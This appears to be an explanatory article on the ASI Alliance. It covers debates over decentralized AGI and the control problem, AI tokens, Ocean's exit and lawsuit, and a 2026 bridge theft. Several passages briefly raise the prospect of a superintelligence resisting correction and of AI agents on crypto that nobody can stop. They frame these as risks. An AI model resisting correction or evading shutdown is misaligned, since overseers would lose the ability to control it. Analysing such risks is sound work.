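Goertzel's prototype agent, OmegaClaw, already fails in small ways. It has sometimes disabled itself with a bad change to its code, or misunderstood what a user wanted and done the wrong thing. At the time of the debate, it had no sophisticated goal system, and Goertzel said it was not intelligent enough to be dangerous in itself. He planned to add goals based on compassion and see how they worked.

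### Does decentralization help with control?

In 2015 Goertzel wrote that open-source development would probably produce several AGIs that had to coordinate with one another. He called it "open to debate" whether this would prevent disasters better than a single project, but guessed that it would. By 2025 he was calling decentralized development "technically safer". He compared it to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software, and argued that a system shaped by thousands or millions of people is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals.

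Bostrom, who has analyzed openness in AI development, agrees with part of this. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because they get more objective feedback on performance. Outside researchers may notice what insiders miss, and he thinks developers should share safety techniques as widely as they can without revealing too much else.

But open-source software becomes safer because people find flaws and then fix them. They may have no time to fix a flaw that appears only when a system is powerful enough to resist correction, even if thousands of people have read the code.

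Some supporters of openness hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts that this would necessarily protect people, because competition among members of our own species did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside us. Open development could also lead many groups to use the same code, so their AIs could all have the same flaw.

Goertzel agreed with Shapira that joining many selfish, power-seeking AIs together might not help much, and that he was relying on each AI to care about sentient life. Distributing the AIs therefore doesn't replace the work of giving them good values.

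### Many developers or one controller

Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it makes the race to superintelligence closer. Suppose a leading developer needs six months to build and test a control mechanism after the rest of its system is ready. If its rivals have the same code and are only weeks behind, it can't stop for six months without losing its lead. It could also lose its lead if the safe version of its system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more groups there are near the front, the more likely at least one will carry on without safeguards. Good gave a similar reason, competition between countries, for changing his mind in 1998.

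The Alliance's side replies that a single controller could be a catastrophe even if the technology worked perfectly. A government with an obedient superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state and leave its own citizens unable to resist. Goertzel's review quotes Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer, who called restricting AGI to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny". Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI. Elon Musk defended OpenAI on the same grounds when he helped found it in 2015, saying that the best protection was for as many people as possible to have AI.

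Bostrom thinks openness in the final stages of developing superintelligence would, on balance, probably increase the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, though he calls his conclusions tentative. He sees more benefit in openness now, while superintelligence is still some way off. A developer could share its work early and stop later, but then nobody could rely on its promise to share the results.

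This objection is stronger while the control problem remains unsolved. If nobody can control a superintelligence, spreading its ownership does little to protect anyone, and having more developers makes it harder to delay building one. If researchers solve that problem, who gives the orders matters much more, and so does the Alliance's concern about concentrated power.

In 2012 Goertzel himself suggested a form of central authority, an "AGI Nanny" that would temporarily protect humanity from dangerous technologies while more advanced AGI developed at a measured pace. He conceded that it would in a sense be a "police state", though he hoped a compassionate one. To protect the whole world, such a system would probably need the kind of power that he doesn't trust governments to hold.

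He does not think governments can stop AGI development by agreement. In his review he argued that they already struggle to control nuclear weapons, which require specialized materials and expensive machinery and have few obvious commercial uses. Supporters of a treaty reply that countries may not have to race. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, each country would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the others to do the same. The difficulty would then be establishing that trust, for example through inspections.

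Advanced AI would be easier to inspect if it needed large data centers, which are expensive and hard to hide. If Goertzel succeeds in running AGI partly on people's phones and laptops, there may be no small set of sites to inspect. Communities on his network could still vote to pause an upgrade, but anyone who disagreed could copy the open-source code and continue elsewhere. Goertzel accepts that people with bad aims could do this, but expects them to make slower progress than the wider community of developers.

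## Is the Alliance decentralized in practice, and is the name hype?

Goertzel is counting on a network that no company or government controls. Critics of AI tokens (crypto tokens marketed on their connection with AI) doubt that projects like his are building one. They make three claims, which need separate evidence: that the AI runs on ordinary servers, that insiders make the important decisions, and that words like "superintelligence" are there to sell tokens.

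### Where the AI runs

*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compares ten AI tokens, including FET, AGIX and OCEAN. It lists where each project does its computing, what its token pays for and how the project hopes to make money. Mafrur, who works in applied finance at Macquarie University in Australia, relied on white papers, project websites and earlier research, and did not test the software.

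In nine of the ten projects, most or all of the AI runs off-chain (on ordinary servers outside the blockchain). The exception is Cortex, which runs models on its own chain but has few users. Fetch.ai's agents work off-chain and use the blockchain mainly to settle payments and confirm identities. SingularityNET's developers host their services on outside servers, and the chain handles listings and payments. Ocean kept its data off-chain and used the chain to record who could access it.

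Running a large language model on a blockchain would be far too expensive, because the computers that maintain a blockchain repeat one another's work to agree on the result, and they would have to repeat the model's calculations thousands of times. Blockchains also process far fewer transactions per second than a busy AI service needs. To work around this limit, SingularityNET bundles many calls into one payment, and Fetch.ai built its own faster chain.

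But buyers can't check what they get. If a customer pays for an answer from a large model, the blockchain records the payment, but not whether the provider ran that model, substituted a cheaper one or made up the answer. To find out, the customer would often have to repeat the calculation, which defeats the purpose of paying someone else to do it. Some projects hold the payment in escrow or publish providers' reputations. Mafrur points out that these measures make cheating riskier but can't guarantee a correct result.

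Off-chain computing can be spread among many owners, but the buyer still has to trust whichever developer answers the request. Customers of large AI companies have a similar problem, but those companies don't promise to remove the need for trust.

Despite its subtitle, *The Illusion of Decentralized AI?*, Mafrur's review calls Fetch.ai "a strong example" of how a blockchain can coordinate AI systems in the real world, and mentions uses such as supply chains, parking and electric charging networks. But its main source on Fetch.ai is the company's own 2018 white paper, and it gives no figures for how many people use these services, so it is better evidence of what Fetch.ai designed than of what customers do with it. Mafrur describes usage of SingularityNET and Ocean as modest and says many of their offerings differ little from what people can get elsewhere, often for free.

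### What blockchain tools could add

Some tools that crypto developers use could help buyers check results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the two technologies can do for each other. One tool is a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced an output from a given input. Checking the proof usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Another is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that runs a program and issues a certificate of what it ran. Either could confirm that a provider used the promised model, but not that the model was safe or its answer true.

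In 2025 Mafrur reported that proofs for machine learning worked only with small models, and that buyers using trusted hardware have to trust the chip's maker instead of the server's operator. Neither tool needs a token like FET, since an ordinary company could offer the same certificates and take payment by credit card.

Allen and colleagues are more doubtful about decentralized governance and infrastructure, which mainstream AI developers have not really adopted. They write that the industry has focused on showing that people can train large models in a decentralized way, and now needs to show how the cost compares with a centralized service's. They see promise in crypto payments between software agents, which is close to Fetch.ai's main business, because fees can be low and an agent doesn't need an account in a person's name. But they want evidence that crypto handles these payments better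 than ordinary payment systems.

Several of these researchers work at crypto companies, including Ava Labs and Offchain Labs, so they had little reason to understate the benefits. They also warn that combining AI agents with crypto could produce agents that nobody can stop. That risk would be most serious with an AGI that runs worldwide and has no owner, as Goertzel imagines.

### What FET holders decide

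The Alliance's claim that all decisions go through FET voting is partly true. According to the ASI Alliance's *Governance*, FET holders can propose and vote on Fetch.ai's network upgrades, funding and operating rules. They also choose which projects receive grants from SingularityNET's Deep Funding program.

Ocean, by contrast, had once let token holders vote on grants through OceanDAO, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which is a group that manages shared funds through token votes and smart contracts. By April 2025, the ASI Alliance was describing OceanDAO as "sunset", or closed, and Ocean's foundation as the steward of its core infrastructure.

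On 9 October 2025 Ocean left the Alliance with immediate effect, without a vote by FET holders. Ocean said it wanted independent funding and a separate token economy. It planned to use part of the profits from its technology to buy back and destroy OCEAN, permanently reducing the supply. The next day Sheikh complained of a "unilateral decision" made without warning, in a post collected by Bubblemaps (2025), a firm that traces token movements. Fetch.ai was milder in its official response, saying the Alliance had always depended on "voluntary cooperation", as The Block reported. Voluntary cooperation is a reasonable way to run a partnership, but it lets a founding member make one of the Alliance's biggest decisions alone.

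### The dispute over 286 million FET

The two sides soon argued about money. Ocean had converted about 661 million OCEAN into 286 million FET at the agreed rate. By 14 October, nearly 270 million of those FET had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private trading firm, according to Bubblemaps data reported by Unchained. People usually send tokens there to sell them. The blockchain records show the transfers but don't establish who had a right to the money.

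On 4 November, three token holders and Fetch.ai, acting through a company called Fetch Compute, filed a class action in federal court in New York. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* lists the defendants as Ocean's foundation, OceanDAO, a Cayman Islands entity called Ocean Expeditions, and three co-founders, including Pon and McConaghy, who formerly represented Ocean on the Alliance's council.

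The plaintiffs allege that Ocean promised to reserve about 700 million OCEAN as rewards for its community. Ocean had called OceanDAO "fully decentralized and autonomous", but the plaintiffs say a small group controlled it. They allege that this group moved the tokens to Ocean Expeditions in June 2025, began converting them to FET in July and sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the circulating supply. They accuse the defendants of fraud and breach of contract, among other things, and want damages and the return of any profits.

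Ocean denies wrongdoing. Okoth (2025), in *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens*, reports Ocean's position that Ocean Expeditions owns the tokens and holds them for the community's benefit. Ocean says neither Ocean Expeditions nor OceanDAO signed the merger agreement, so neither owes the Alliance anything. Its lawyer told CryptoSlate that the lawsuit seemed "designed for consumption on social media".

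Ocean also claims that Fetch.ai is the one in breach. It says the merger agreement requires Fetch.ai to put another 110.9 million FET into the contract that converts OCEAN. At the agreed rate, that would be enough to convert about 256 million OCEAN, close to the 270 million that holders had not converted when Ocean left.

A settlement looked possible on 24 October, when the news site Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET. Three days later Ocean said the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, and the lawsuit followed the next week. Goertzel said Ocean's recent actions had "very unpleasantly surprised" him, but left the legal questions to the lawyers.

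In February 2026 Ocean's founders asked a Manhattan court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, they argued that the court had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralized organization. How decentralized OceanDAO really was could affect who is legally responsible for it. CryptoSlate notes that American courts have treated DAOs as ordinary associations when the courts could identify who controlled them. Law360 had listed no ruling by May 2026, and the accusations remain unproven.

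Whoever wins, the dispute exposed a gap in the Alliance's oversight. On 21 October 2025 Sheikh, the Alliance's chairman, offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify OceanDAO's signatories (the people whose keys controlled its tokens) and their connections to Ocean's foundation. He apparently didn't know, or couldn't prove, who controlled a holding worth more than a tenth of the FET in circulation. The holding belonged to an organization that the Alliance had described six months earlier as closed.

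### The theft of September 2026

A theft in September 2026 raised similar questions about Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. Both run bridges, which let people move tokens between blockchains, usually by locking tokens on one chain and releasing the same number on another. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) reports that one attacker took 8.7 million FET from Fetch.ai's bridge and created 400 million tokens of NuNet, a computing network linked to SingularityNET.

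Hours later the attacker used SingularityNET's bridge to create 900 million AGIX, equal to 45 percent of the AGIX that existed before the merger. The attacker also created 500 million tokens for each of two outside projects. Token holders had not voted to issue any of these tokens.

The attacker made about $2.25 million, more than half of it from selling the FET. The counterfeit tokens were worth far more on paper, but few people wanted to buy them. Half a billion tokens of one project, Cogito, sold for $30.

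According to the crypto news site Rekt, the attacker had reached SingularityNET's cloud systems, and the new AGIX tokens carried valid signatures. Anyone with the right keys could issue tokens, whatever the holders wanted. The attacker also stole from sixteen wallets, including four that the analytics firm Bitquery had earlier linked to SingularityNET or NuNet staff, and took almost $290,000 from a payroll contract. White wrote that this suggested significant access to all three companies' systems in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, part of a long-running chronicle of crypto failures.

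Many people owned the tokens, but a few keys held by closely connected companies controlled the bridges. The direct damage to FET was small. The stolen tokens were about 0.3 percent of the planned supply, and the price fell 5 percent. Bitquery's warning that most of the signing keys had not changed was more worrying because it suggested that the companies had not fully secured their systems.

Supporters of decentralized AI often argue that it removes single points of failure. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) make this case in *SoK*, a review of the field. Some of them work at FLock.io, which runs its own decentralized AI platform. They concede that decentralization doesn't automatically improve security, because some participants protect themselves less well than others and give attackers more ways in. The Alliance's projects had both problems, because attackers could target several connected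 organizations and a few keys mattered more than everything else.

Lui and colleagues count rewards for contributors as a form of decentralization, alongside data, computing, ownership and governance. They accept a project as decentralized AI if it meets "some or all" of these criteria. The Alliance could pass this lenient test just because its networks pay contributors in tokens and hold votes.

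### The price of FET

Traders were buying AI tokens as a theme before the Alliance existed. Mafrur cites two studies of what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, one by Saggu and Ante and the other by Ante and Demir. AI-related tokens rose unusually fast, with peak gains above 41 percent within two weeks. ChatGPT doesn't run on a blockchain, so its release didn't give these projects a new product. The price rise alone doesn't show whether buyers expected demand for all kinds of AI to grow or simply wanted anything with "AI" attached to it.

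FET has lost about 95 percent of its value since the founders signed the merger. Each average price in the table is the reported dollar value of a group of tokens divided by their number. The later figures come from reports by Unchained, Bubblemaps and Toon.

| Date | Tokens valued | Dollars per FET |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The planned merged supply | 2.85 |
| From July 2025 | Ocean's FET at conversion | 0.67 |
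| By 14 October 2025 | Ocean's FET sent to Binance or a trading firm | 0.44 |
| 21 October 2025 | One transfer linked to Ocean | 0.26 |
| September 2026 | FET sold by the attacker | 0.14 |

The last figure is probably a little below the market price, because selling millions of tokens at once pushes the price down.

Fetch.ai blames Ocean's sales for part of the fall. Selling more than a tenth of the circulating supply within a few months could lower the price, but FET lost about three quarters of its value before Ocean began converting its community tokens, and it roughly halved again in the year after Ocean left. Ocean's sales could explain at most part of the drop from 67 to 26 cents. Even that is unclear, because FET was down only 3.8 percent after the news of Ocean's exit, according to The Block, and the whole crypto market fell sharply on 10 October 2025, the day after the exit.

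A general decline in crypto doesn't explain the whole fall either, since Bitcoin was trading at about $85,000 around the time of the theft, higher than in March 2024. Smaller tokens tend to swing more than Bitcoin, so some of FET's losses may still reflect a wider loss of interest in small tokens. Another likely explanation is that buyers in early 2024 expected people to use these networks much more than they did. That would fit Mafrur's description of modest usage, but nobody has properly separated these causes. The fall doesn't prove that the founders were insincere, since investors can overpay for serious research too.

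### The critics of AI tokens and the replies

Most criticism of AI tokens is not specific to the Alliance. Allen and colleagues are describing the crypto industry in general when they write that many projects are "decentralized in name only". White names the Alliance, but in connection with the theft. Mafrur discusses the merger and warns that some AI tokens may work mainly as speculative investments, but leaves open whether decentralized AI will prove to be an illusion.

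The harshest critic, Breitman (2023), wrote before the Alliance existed. In *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party*, she predicted that promoters would sell tokens for access to AI services, tokens that reward people for their data, and tokens with "AI" in the name. Breitman co-founded Tezos, a blockchain that competes for many of the same developers and investors. Her descriptions fit the Alliance fairly well. SingularityNET sold access to AI services, Ocean sold access to data, and the founders put "superintelligence" in the name.

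Breitman's best argument is that AI services don't especially need crypto tokens. Goertzel partly concedes the point, since he would let subscribers pay in dollars and would keep tokens for payments between software agents.

Her argument that people can't sell their personal data because it is already all over the internet is less convincing. Hospital records aren't all over the internet, and Ocean designed a system that lets developers train models on private data without seeing it. Mafrur considers this one of the few areas where decentralized projects might offer something that large cloud companies don't. However, Ocean has left the Alliance, so the system no longer counts as a member's work.

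Breitman also warned about existing crypto businesses that rebrand to follow a fashion. SingularityNET and Fetch.ai can fairly reply that their white papers, published in 2017 and 2018, proposed markets for AI services and software agents years before ChatGPT. The word "superintelligence" entered the shared name only in 2024, after the AI boom had raised the prices of AI tokens. If the founders chose it to attract buyers, they never got the full benefit, because exchanges still list the token as FET.
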